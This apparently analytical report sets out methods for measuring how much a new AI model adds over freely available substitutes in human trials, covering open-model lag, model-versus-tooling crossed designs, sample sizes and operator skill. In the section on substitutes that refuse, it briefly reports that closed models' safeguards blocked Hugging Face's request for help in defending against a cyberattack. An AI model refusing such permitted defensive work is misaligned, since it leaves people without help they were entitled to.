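The hobbyist's figure also depends on what she knows. If a friend tells her that she can rent access to the open model for a few dollars, her replacement improves from 30% to 45% and the new model's value drops from 25 points to 10, although neither model has changed. Prices this low are realistic. AISI calculated that a long test run of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. For many people, the obstacle to using an open model may therefore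 be a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of money.

### Substitutes that are out of reach, refuse or take too long

Some open models are too large for almost anyone to run at home. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up 2.8 terabytes, nearly ninety times the 32 gigabytes of memory on a top consumer graphics card. But few people need to run it themselves. *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (@IT, 2026), a Japanese article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that Kimi K3 is impractical to run locally but costs about half as much to use as Claude Opus 4.8.

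So Kimi K3 can be the replacement for someone who is willing to send her work to a hosting company, but someone who has to keep everything on her own computer needs a smaller model. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less. Her replacement could therefore be up to a year behind the best closed models, even when the largest open model is much closer.

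A commercial model that refuses a task cannot serve as the substitute for that task, however capable it is. @IT reports that when the model-hosting platform Hugging Face was fighting off a cyberattack in 2026, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the request. Hugging Face used an open GLM model instead, which The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies as GLM-5.2. The replacement for that task and operator was therefore the weaker open model.

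Capability rankings can hide the effect of safeguards. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the capabilities of the leading closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, although the public versions have them on. In separate tests with safeguards on, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the US models did. A team that wants to know what the public could do without a new model should test the substitutes in the form the public gets, and keep checking them for changes. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues found that a publicly available model began refusing much more often while their team was still preparing its study.

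A free tool can also fail as a substitute because it takes too long to use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) models a person's chance of success as a function of the hours she works, weights it by how long people are willing to keep going, and counts safeguards as extra hours. The same calculation works for a free tool that is slow or awkward to set up. Suppose half of a group of hobbyists give up on a task after 5 hours and the other half after 20. With a free open model, 5% succeed by hour 5 and 60% by hour 20, compared with 40% and 65% for a paid model that works immediately.

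A trial that kept everyone working for 20 hours would find a difference of only 5 points. When people stop as they normally would, the free model's success rate is the average of 5% and 60%, or 32.5%, and the paid model's is 52.5%, a difference of 20 points. Researchers can make the same mistake by installing the open model for participants beforehand, since that removes much of what makes it a poor substitute. (Whether the substitute should get the same agent software as the new model is a different question.)

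### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model and found the most recent date on which the best model then available was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. This test favors open models, because they count as having caught up if they come out ahead in just 5% of repeated resamplings of the data. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright, the lag rose to six months.

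AISI found that two open models lagged closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with lags of six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not itself at the frontier, so its lag on this test was probably more than seven months. AISI considers the long simulations weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, and it warns against applying any of these results to other capabilities.

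Other testers get somewhat different numbers. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cyber and six months behind overall. It had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind overall (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). In October 2026, Epoch AI placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber. Most recently, on 3 December, Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. These estimates use different tests and different models, so they don't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

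The true lag may be longer than most of these figures because, according to Epoch AI, open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and closed companies don't always release their best models. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but warns that private tests can exaggerate it if they run open models through hosting companies that serve degraded versions. GLM-5.2's developer placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found that it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software benchmark.

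The open-model lag also matters only to people whose replacement is an open model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 on Epoch AI's index when it came out in April 2026. Without GPT-5.5, a subscriber could have used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 156.6. Someone who needed open weights could have used Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Each score is uncertain by several points, but the subscriber clearly had the closer substitute.

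### Why a lag in months is not a difference in performance

A lag compares release dates, while value above replacement compares scores at the same time. A short lag can go with a large gap if closed models have improved quickly since the release of the closed model that the open model matches. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60. Later scores in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* were 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka put only 93 days behind, and 65 for the leading closed model. The gaps of 9 and 18 points are not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis changed its method between the two reports.

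The gap also varies widely by task. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on a set of competition mathematics problems. On a benchmark that involved porting programs between languages, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. Someone who uses GLM-5.2, the free model, therefore loses almost nothing on the mathematics but may lose a lot when porting a program.

The same gap in capability changes success rates by different amounts depending on how hard the tasks are. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a lead of 200 points multiplies them by about 3.2. That would raise a success rate of 50% to 76%, but it would raise a rate of 2% on harder tasks only to 6%, and a rate of 95% on easier tasks only to 98%. According to the RedMonk analysis described by @IT, what matters in practice is whether a model is good enough for the job. The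 analysis suggests that closed models reached a generally useful level in November 2025 and open models did so between April and July 2026. For work at that level, the closed models' advantage may have been large in January 2026 and small by August, even if the lag stayed the same.

All of these scores come from models working alone. An operator's skill affects how much she gets from each model, so the 36-point difference on the porting benchmark could become much smaller, or occasionally larger, when people use the models. No formula based on months or index points can predict which will happen.

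## How can a trial separate the model from the tools around it?

A company may release a new model inside new agent software, which lets the model open files, run code and correct its own mistakes over many steps without waiting for the user. Suppose one group in a trial gets this package and the other gets an older model in an ordinary chat window. Because the groups differ in both model and software, random assignment can't separate the effects of the two. The researchers would learn how much better people did with the package, but not whether they would have done just as well with the older model in the same software.

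Tools can make a large difference. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), participants solved 25% of programming tasks correctly with GitHub Copilot and 60% with OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs code itself. The standard errors were 10 and 11 percentage points, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 35 points. The study also compared two whole products, so the gap is due entirely to the tools only if the models inside them were equally good.

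Even a chat window includes software besides the model. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noted that participants usually get a model together with hidden instructions, safety filters and plugins, and that unannounced changes to any of these can affect the results. If a provider changes one product's filters halfway through a trial comparing models, the people running it may mistake the effect for a difference between the models.

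### Model value and product value

A team can reasonably ask what the model adds when everyone has the same tools, or what the whole product adds over the best free product. In the notation used earlier, with t for tooling and s for skill:

- model value = Y(m, t, s) − Y(r, t, s)
- product value = Y(m, t_m, s) − Y(r, t_r, s)

Here t_m stands for the tools that come with the new model and t_r for those that come with the best free product. Model value is the value above replacement defined earlier, and it depends on which tools the team holds fixed.

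Model value suits decisions about the model alone. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can use the model in any software they like, so the tools the developer sells with it matter little. Product value suits a buyer choosing between two subscriptions, or a developer deciding whether to launch a package that people can't take apart.

The best free product doesn't necessarily contain the best free model, because a weaker model in good agent software may help people more than a stronger one in a chat window. A team that picks its substitute from a ranking of models alone could therefore overstate the product value.

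Kelly and colleagues advise researchers to give every group the same interface, with the AI features disabled for the comparison group, and not to bundle AI with better software. This is good advice for measuring model value, but it would leave out part of product value, because people who use a free chatbot instead don't get the paid product's interface.

### The crossed design

To separate the two effects, researchers can test each model with each set of tools. Statisticians call this a crossed or factorial design. With two models and two sets of tools, it needs four groups. The scores below are invented.

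| | Plain tools | Agent tools | Gain from the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| New model | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Gain from the model | 0.05 | 0.20 | |

A trial of the new package against the old chat window would find only the raw gap, 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. The other two groups show that the new model adds 0.05 with plain tools and 0.20 with agent tools. The difference between those gains is the interaction:

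(0.70 − 0.50) − (0.45 − 0.40) = 0.15

The interaction is also 0.15 when calculated from the tools' gains, which are 0.25 with the new model and 0.10 with the old one. The raw gap of 0.30 is therefore the sum of the model's gain with plain tools (0.05), the tools' gain with the old model (0.10) and the interaction (0.15).

An interaction like this could easily arise with agent software, because errors accumulate over many steps. Suppose an old model gets each step right 97% of the time and a new one 99%. On a one-step question, they differ by two percentage points. On a task where all 20 steps must be right, the old model succeeds 54% of the time and the new one 82%. The interaction can also be negative, for instance if the software mostly catches mistakes that only the old model makes.

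The 0.15 appears only when people have both the new model and the agent tools, so the order in which we add them decides which one gets the credit for it. If we upgrade the model first, it adds 0.05 and the tools then add 0.25. If we upgrade the tools first, they add 0.10 and the model then adds 0.20. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives 0.125 to the model and 0.175 to the tools. This splits the interaction equally, but nothing in the data justifies an equal split. The model's share of the raw gap of 0.30 could therefore be 17%, 42% or 67%, depending on how we divide the interaction in the same four scores.

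The decision usually settles which comparison to report.

| Decision | Figure to report |
|---|---|
| Withhold the new model from people who can use agent tools with the old one | 0.20 |
| Withhold the new model from people who have only a chat window | 0.05 |
| Release the agent tools to people who have only the old model | 0.10 |
| Release the agent tools to people who already have the new model | 0.25 |
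| Launch both together when people could otherwise get neither | 0.30 |
| Divide credit or a bonus between the model team and the tools team | 0.125 and 0.175 |

Only the last row requires Shapley values. No two groups in the trial differ by 0.125, so nobody gains or loses that amount when a developer releases or withholds the model, though Shapley values may still be a fair way to divide a bonus.

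Tool availability can change over time. If another company offers free agent software that works as well with the old model as the new package's tools do, the best free product scores 0.50 instead of 0.40, and the new package's product value falls from 0.30 to 0.20. Readers can make this correction themselves if the team publishes all four scores.

### An example with real data

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to recreate a target picture by writing prompts for an image generator. They randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting their prompts, and scored each picture by its similarity to the target. People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people with DALL-E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations.

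The researchers then ran the prompts from both groups through both models. Prompts are the operator's work, not part of the tooling, but the same arithmetic applies to separating a model from its tools. The table shows gains over DALL-E 2 running the prompts its own users wrote.

| | Prompts by DALL-E 2 users | Prompts by DALL-E 3 users |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0.0020 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 | 0.0164 |

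Jahani and colleagues credit about half of the improvement to the model and half to the way people adapted their prompts, but this is not the only defensible split, because the shares depend on which is changed first. They change the model first, which adds 0.0084, or 51% of the total. If we change the prompts first, they add only 0.0020 and the model adds the other 0.0144, or 88%. The Shapley split, which averages the two orders, gives the model about 70%. The 88% and 70% figures are imprecise because the 0.0020 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

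Running the same prompts again is much cheaper than recruiting two more groups. It worked here because the image generator had no memory, so it handled each prompt independently. In a conversation, a person's second message depends on the first reply, so messages written to one model may make no sense as replies to another. Jahani and colleagues reran all the prompts at the same time, including those sent back to their original model, so that later changes to the models could not distort the comparison.

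Tools can also hide a model's value. DALL-E 3 rewrites prompts by default when used through OpenAI's API, and the researchers had to add a hidden instruction to suppress most of this for the second group. In the third group, which kept the rewriting on, DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 fell 58%, from 0.0164 to 0.0069. GPT-4, which rewrote the prompts, often added details or changed the meaning. That might improve a picture in general, but it doesn't help someone trying to copy one. A team that tested only the default version would have correctly measured the product's value on this task but greatly underestimated the model's.

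### Tools built for one model

Running both models in the same agent software is not enough to hold the tools equal, because developers write such software with a particular model in mind. They choose the wording of the instructions, the format for running a program, and the amount of text supplied at once to suit that model. An older model may fail simply because it uses the wrong format, and the trial would then record a poor fit between model and software as a weakness of the model.

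One remedy is to tune each pairing of model and tools with equal effort. A team could give each pairing 40 hours of an engineer's time and the same number of test runs, on practice tasks that don't appear in the trial. It would then freeze the settings before the first participant starts and publish them. Suppose this raises the old model's score with agent tools from 0.50 to 0.58 and the new model's from 0.70 to 0.72. The new model gains less because its developer had already tuned it. Its value with agent tools falls from 0.20 to 0.14, so nearly a third of its apparent advantage came from software that suited it better.

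Giving both models the same tuning time during the study doesn't make up for a head start. If the developer spent a year fitting the agent software to the new model, 40 hours of tuning won't let the old model catch up. Starting both models from simple, neutral software would be fairer, but both might then perform well below what people could achieve with them in practice. The team could reasonably report scores from before and after tuning, so that readers can see how much the result depends on it.

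Tuning is appropriate when measuring model value but not always when measuring product value. A hobbyist who downloads a free agent gets it as it is, so a trial of product value shouldn't have an engineer spend a week improving it. If volunteers have already adapted the software to an open model and published their settings, the comparison group should have those settings because they are part of the free product.

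Sometimes the old model can't use the new tools at all, perhaps because the tools depend on reading images. People would then go back to the plain tools and score 0.40, so the team couldn't separate the model's effect from the tools' effect. It could report only the 0.30 gap for the package.

### How many people a trial needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly this many people in each of two arms:

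n = 16 × σ² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of scores within an arm. The difference between two averages has a variance of 2σ²/n. For a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, that difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, which is the sum of 1.96 for significance and 0.84 for the 80% chance. Squaring 2.8 and doubling the result gives about 16.

With a standard deviation of 0.25, 16 × σ² is exactly 1, so the number per arm is just 1/d².

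| Difference in the example | Size | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| New package against old chat window | 0.30 | 12 |
| New model against old, with agent tools | 0.20 | 25 |
| Agent tools against plain, with the old model | 0.10 | 100 |
| New model against old, with plain tools | 0.05 | 400 |

A team could therefore show with 24 people in total that the new package is better, but would need 800 to detect what the model adds in a chat window. The confounded comparison is tempting because it is usually the cheapest to run and gives the largest effect.

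The standard deviation of 0.25 suits a graded score between 0 and 1. If participants can only pass or fail, the standard deviation is close to 0.5 when about half of them pass. The trial then needs about four times as many people, as in the earlier pass-or-fail example. At the stricter 0.5% significance level, the 16 in the formula becomes about 27.

Interactions need larger samples still. In a crossed trial with n people in each of the four groups, researchers can estimate the model's average effect by comparing the 2n people who had the new model with the 2n who had the old one. This estimate has a variance of σ²/n. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so its variance is the sum of the variances of four group averages, or 4σ²/n. The variance is four times as large and the standard error twice as large, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting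 an average effect of the same size. For an effect of 0.10, that means 800 people in total instead of 200.

Detecting the interaction of 0.15 in the example would require about 89 people per group, or 356 in all. Interactions are often smaller than the effects they modify. Detecting an interaction half the size of the average effect would require 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect itself.

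Researchers can save money by running only the groups they need for their decision. If everyone already has agent tools, a team can compare the two models in those tools with 25 people each and leave out the chat window. The team won't learn whether the difference between the models depends on the tools, but it may not need to know that for its decision.

A trial can also use fewer people by having each person work under several conditions on different tasks, so that differences between people partly cancel out. If people's scores under two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 50 people in total rather than 200. With this design, researchers have to rotate tasks and conditions, and people may carry over what they learned from one condition to the next.

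### Trials that vary both

Few human trials have varied the model and the tools together. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, list 12 earlier studies of programmers using language models. All 12 tested a single model, either as autocomplete or in a chat window but never both. A small trial outside that list, which *Echoes of AI* (2025) summarises, gave 24 people three Python tasks, one each with Copilot, a GPT-3 chat and ordinary web search. It compared ways of getting help but did not cross them with different models. (Anthropic's virology trial, covered later, included an arm with agent tools.)

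Mozannar and colleagues came much closer to a crossed design. They tested CodeLlama-7b, the larger CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5, each as autocomplete and in a chat window, and included a group with no model. They added a GPT-4o chat group when OpenAI released that model. The 243 participants, mostly computer science students, all used the same editor and had 35 minutes to solve as many programming tasks as they could. They were not allowed to use outside resources.

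The researchers planned for 50 people per condition but had about 30, so they combined the autocomplete and chat groups for each model. People without a model averaged 400 seconds per task. Average times were 78 seconds shorter with GPT-3.5 (p = 0.04), 64 shorter with CodeLlama-34b (p = 0.12) and 60 shorter with GPT-4o (p = 0.10), but 10 seconds longer with CodeLlama-7b. The number of tasks completed did not differ significantly between groups.

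Combining the groups gives each model's average effect across the two interfaces but discards the interaction between model and interface. Mozannar and colleagues say that people performed about equally well with a given model in either interface but rated chat as much more helpful. With 30 people per group, this is weak evidence that the interface made no difference. The reported standard deviation for task times is 153 seconds, so by the formula above, the study would have needed about 104 people per group to reliably detect a difference of 60 seconds, and about 208 per group to detect an interaction of that size.

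Changing the interface also changed the model somewhat, because the autocomplete groups had the basic versions of the models and the chat groups had versions trained for conversation. In chat, CodeLlama-34b took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the other two models. Users experience this delay as part of the model, but faster hosting might remove it. The researchers found no significant effect of the delay on performance. The shared settings also may not have suited every model. All the autocomplete models received the same instruction to write only Python, yet people using CodeLlama-34b complained that it suggested code in the wrong language.

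These results are closer to measuring the value of the model than the value of a product. Mozannar and colleagues point out that commercial products such as Copilot contain more than a single language model, so results from their own simple interface may underestimate how much programmers gain from those products.

### The legal trial and its missing groups

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two AI systems on legal work. OpenAI's o1-preview is a model that reasons through a problem before it answers, and vLex's Vincent AI is a legal assistant that looks up cases and statutes and supplies ready-made prompts. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (AEA RCT Registry, 2024), describes Vincent as built on GPT-4o and lists the "marginal impact of scaffolding", meaning the software around the model, as one motivation.

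The researchers rotated the conditions so that each student did two of the six assignments with no AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. Law professors graded the work from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including accuracy and analysis, and the students reported how long they took. Productivity was the quality score divided by the number of minutes taken. These results cover the 127 students who took part and come from LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), which reports on an earlier version of the paper.

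| Compared with no AI | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality gain, on four of six assignments | 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
| Time saved, on five of six | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |
| Productivity gain | 34% to 140% | 38% to 115% |
| Hallucinations (total count) | 11 | 3 |

The published version puts the significant productivity gains at 50% to 130% across the two systems.

Both systems clearly helped, but the trial can't show how much Vincent's legal tools added, because Vincent and o1-preview differ in both model and tools. The trial didn't test o1-preview with Vincent's tools or Vincent's underlying model without them.

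| | Ordinary chat | Legal tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Not tested | Vincent AI |
| o1-preview | Tested | Not tested |

In the invented example, this is like knowing only that the new model scores 0.45 with plain tools and the old model scores 0.50 with agent tools. The old model looks better by 0.05, even though the new one is better with either set of tools. You also couldn't work out from those two scores that the new model would reach 0.70 with agent tools. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that combining legal retrieval with a reasoning model could give even larger improvements, and LawNext quotes them as saying that the benefits may be "multiplicative". This is a prediction about o1-preview with legal tools, a combination that wasn't tested.

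An earlier trial can't reliably fill the GPT-4o cell, because it tested GPT-4 and used different assignments. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) gave law students GPT-4 without legal tools and found large gains in speed but only slight and inconsistent gains in quality. Johnston, in *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)*, treats that trial and the Vincent trial together as "particularly strong evidence" that systems with retrieval offer more than general-purpose models like GPT-4. But Vincent ran on GPT-4o, and students also did better work with o1-preview, which had no legal retrieval, so newer models or different assignments could explain much of the contrast. According to the registration, any comparison with the earlier trial would be exploratory because the assignments differed.

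The researchers could have measured what Vincent's tools added to its model by including one more condition, GPT-4o in an ordinary chat window. The comparison would still have measured the combined effect of retrieval, ready-made prompts and interface. With the same 127 students, each assignment would have had about 32 people per condition instead of 42, and the smallest difference that the trial could reliably detect on a single assignment would have risen from about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. That seems a small loss of sensitivity in exchange for answering the question in the registration.

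## How can a trial allow for differences in operator skill?

The legal trial recruited only students, but people who use a model outside a trial may be beginners or have twenty years of experience. In the notation Y(a, t, s), s stands for two kinds of skill. Domain knowledge is what someone knows about the subject of the task, such as an accountant's knowledge of accounting. AI proficiency is the ability to get useful work out of a model, which includes knowing what to ask, how to divide a job and when to distrust an answer.

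### How each kind of skill changes the result

Either kind can raise or lower a model's value above replacement, depending on what is new about the model. The success rates below are invented.

| Skill | What the new model does better | Less skilled: free model → new model | More skilled: free model → new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Supplies facts that experts already know | 30% → 50% | 75% → 80% |
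| Domain knowledge | Offers better ideas, mixed with errors that only experts catch | 10% → 12% | 35% → 55% |
| AI proficiency | Copes with vague requests | 30% → 50% | 48% → 52% |
| AI proficiency | Handles long jobs, if the user divides and checks them | 10% → 15% | 25% → 50% |

In the first row, an expert gains 5 percentage points and a novice gains 20. In the next row, the expert gains 20 and the novice gains 2. A trial that recruited only novices would therefore overstate the model's value to experts on the first task and understate it on the second.

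Real trials have found both patterns, though they compared AI with no AI rather than one model with another. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of customer support in which mainly the less skilled workers became more productive. In a study of law exams, the weakest students gained a great deal from AI and the strongest did worse with it. Among small-business owners in Kenya, however, high performers benefited from AI advice, while low performers tended to do worse when they followed it.

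Domain knowledge may also affect how much of a model's output people can use. In *Evaluations at Work*, Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues (2025) studied people doing a financial valuation with a language model. Using more of the model's material was generally associated with better work, but the association was weaker when the material was far from what the person already knew. This is a correlation within conversations, so it may partly reflect which people asked for unfamiliar material.

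Researchers can test domain knowledge with a short task done without AI. AI proficiency is harder to measure. *CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang et al., 2026) paired 93 professionals with AI agents on tasks from their own occupations. Practical experience with language models predicted how well people worked with the agents, but self-reported attitudes largely did not. The correlation with experience was only 0.297, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in people's ranks. A short practice task with an AI model, given to everyone before the trial, would probably be a better test.

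### Randomisation and stratification

Random assignment makes skill equal across the arms on average, but not in every trial. Suppose half of the participants are experienced and each arm has 50 people, about the usual size. In roughly a third of such trials, the share of experienced people will differ between the arms by more than 10 percentage points. If experienced people score 0.30 higher, a 10-point imbalance shifts the estimate by 0.03, which is a large error if the true value above replacement is 0.10.

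Stratification prevents this. The researchers measure skill beforehand, group people with similar scores, and randomise within each group, so every arm gets the same mix. They can then estimate the model's value separately for each group. Stratifying by both kinds of skill might give four groups, from people who are weak in both to people who are strong in both. Each group will be small, and showing that the model's value differs between groups takes far more people than measuring its average value, just as detecting an interaction between model and tools does.

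Researchers who didn't stratify by skill can still adjust for it in the analysis if they measured it before people used the assigned model. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 management consultants a task without AI before assigning them to conditions. Adding their scores on this task and some personal characteristics to the analysis barely changed the estimated effects of AI, which suggests that randomisation had already balanced the groups well.

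They also split the consultants into a top and a bottom half by their first scores and found that the bottom half improved more with AI. But that finding compares the scores people got with AI to their own earlier scores without it. Some people land in the bottom half because they had a bad day, and they would tend to do better on the next task even without AI, an effect called regression to the mean. Comparing the bottom half of the AI group with the bottom half of the control group, on the same task, avoids this problem.

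### Crossover trials

In a crossover trial, each participant works with both the new model and the replacement, on different tasks and in random order. Her score with one model is compared with her own score with the other, so any skill that helps her equally with both cancels out. (Amazon's trial, covered in the next section, included a crossover arm.)

The order in which each person uses the two models must be random because people improve with practice. Suppose the new model's true value above replacement is 0.10 and everyone scores 0.06 higher on the second task. People who use the replacement first will appear to gain 0.16 from the new model, and people who use the new model first will appear to gain 0.04. With equal numbers of people in each order, the average is the true value, 0.10.

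But the average will be wrong if people learn something from the new model that helps them with the replacement afterwards. If this raises their later score with the replacement by 0.04, people who start with the new model appear to gain nothing from it, and the average falls to 0.08. Using a different task in each session won't prevent this if people learned a general technique. A break between sessions may help with tiredness, but people are unlikely to forget a useful technique in a week. Researchers who suspect such carry-over can compare only the first sessions, before anyone has used the other model, but they lose the benefit of comparing people with themselves.

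Shao and colleagues used a related design with five agents. Their participants completed 386 sessions, about four each, with randomly chosen agents. Each score from 0 to 100 was modelled as

score = agent's skill + person's skill + noise

If each person had used only one agent, a high score could have been due to either the agent or the person. Because people used several, two agents can be compared even if no one used both of them. If one person scores 10 points higher with agent A than with B, and another scores 5 points higher with B than with C, the model estimates that A is 15 points ahead of C.

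Among the three agents that run in a terminal, Anthropic's Claude Code ranked first when working with people, although OpenAI's Codex did better when the agents worked alone. Claude Code was also one of the two AI judges that graded the work. It may have favoured its own output, though averaging the judges' scores should reduce that bias. The equation is a larger limitation for measuring value above replacement, because in it, one agent's advantage over another is the same for every user. It can correct a ranking for differences in skill, but it can't show whether novices or experts gain more.

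### A model with terms for person, task and assistant

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024) describes its simplest form, in which the probability that person i answers question j correctly is σ(sᵢ − dⱼ). Here sᵢ is the person's skill, dⱼ is the question's difficulty, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equivalently, sᵢ − dⱼ is the log odds of a correct answer.

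An uplift trial can extend this with terms for the assistant:

- working alone: log-odds of success = θᵢ − dⱼ
- working with assistant a: log-odds of success = κᵢ − dⱼ + βₐ + γₐxᵢ

Here θᵢ is the person's ability without AI and κᵢ is her ability with it, both measured relative to the average participant. βₐ is the assistant's average effect, xᵢ is her score on a skill test before the trial, and γₐ is how much the assistant's effect changes with that score. A team that tests both kinds of skill can include a separate x and γ for each. In a crossover trial, it would also add a term for whether the task came first or second. This is called a mixed model when it treats the people and tasks as samples from larger populations, which keeps a few lucky answers from greatly inflating the estimate of someone's ability.

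When the formula for the replacement is subtracted from the one for the new model, κᵢ and dⱼ cancel, leaving the new model's value above replacement for person i:

(βₘ − βᵣ) + (γₘ − γᵣ)xᵢ

This is still in log-odds, so, as with the capability scores, the same value means a smaller gain in success rate for someone who succeeds 90% of the time than for someone who succeeds half the time. Less skilled people can therefore gain more percentage points even if γₘ and γᵣ are equal. To report an average gain in success rates, the team has to predict each person's chance of success with each model on each task and average the differences.

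*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) uses item response theory to separate people's ability alone from their ability with AI. Its 667 participants solved reasoning problems with and without a model. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points over working alone, and that the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. If Llama is the replacement, GPT-4o's value above replacement is 6 points, about a fifth of its uplift over no model. Participants with lower ability gained the most from AI, though those with higher ability still did best overall.

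Riedl and Rosas (2026) report in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that treating θ and κ as separate abilities predicted people's answers clearly better than treating them as one, improving the predictive score by 50.9 (standard error 10.2). Being good at the problems is therefore different from being good at solving them with AI, so a test of domain knowledge can't replace a test of AI proficiency. People who were better at inferring what others know and think (theory of mind) did better with AI but no better alone.

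The study also found that people improved on questions the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they were doing more than copying its answers. Some of this improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice, because Riedl and Rosas describe people who answered a question incorrectly alone and then correctly with AI. A group that made its second attempt without AI would show how much a second attempt helps by itself.

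A more complicated model of how each person's results vary with question difficulty did not improve the predictions. The sum of ability and difficulty was enough for these data, though it may not be for a two-week project, where an early mistake can spoil all the later work. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that data from AI benchmarks often differ from the human test data for which the standard methods were designed. An uplift trial does have human participants, but with a hundred people doing a few tasks each, its estimates of individual ability will be rough.

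Scores from models working alone can't replace the estimates of βₐ. *ChatBench*, a study of 7,336 conversations between people and two language models, found that a model's accuracy when working alone did not predict how accurate people were when they used it.

### From the sample to the population

Even a perfectly balanced trial gives the wrong average for a population whose mix of skills is different. Suppose the new model's value above replacement is 0.20 for novices and 0.05 for experienced users. If 80% of the people in the trial are novices, the average is

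0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.17

If only 30% of the people affected by the decision are novices, the right average for them is

0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.095

The trial's average would be nearly twice as large as it should be. Reweighting corrects this by weighting each group's result by its share of the population instead of its share of the trial. It requires only the results for each group and an estimate of the population shares.

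The corrected figure is less certain because it gives the most weight to the group with the fewest participants. A trial with 200 people in two equal arms would have only 20 experienced people per arm. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error rises from about 0.035 for the original average to 0.057 for the reweighted one. An estimate of 0.095 would then not be statistically significant, although 0.17 would have been. The team would need more than 500 people with the wrong mix to match the precision of 200 with the right mix, so recruiting enough experienced users from the start would take far fewer participants.

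Reweighting also assumes that experienced people in the trial resemble experienced people outside it. It can't help if the trial recruited no experienced people, or if those it recruited differ from the target population in something the researchers didn't measure, such as motivation. For misuse, nobody has a reliable count of how many potential attackers are novices, so a team can publish the results for each group and show how the average changes with the assumed mix.

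### Skill gained during the trial

Researchers should adjust for skill measured before a trial but not for skill that people gain during it. If people learn to write detailed requests because a new model responds well to them, that gain in skill is part of the model's effect.

In an invented trial, 30% of people using the replacement become proficient by the end, compared with 70% of people using the new model.

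| | Free model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who did not become proficient | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| People who became proficient | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Everyone | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.18 |

The new model's value above replacement is 0.18. An analyst who compares only people who were equally proficient at the end of the trial would report 0.10 and miss the 0.08 that comes from more people becoming proficient.

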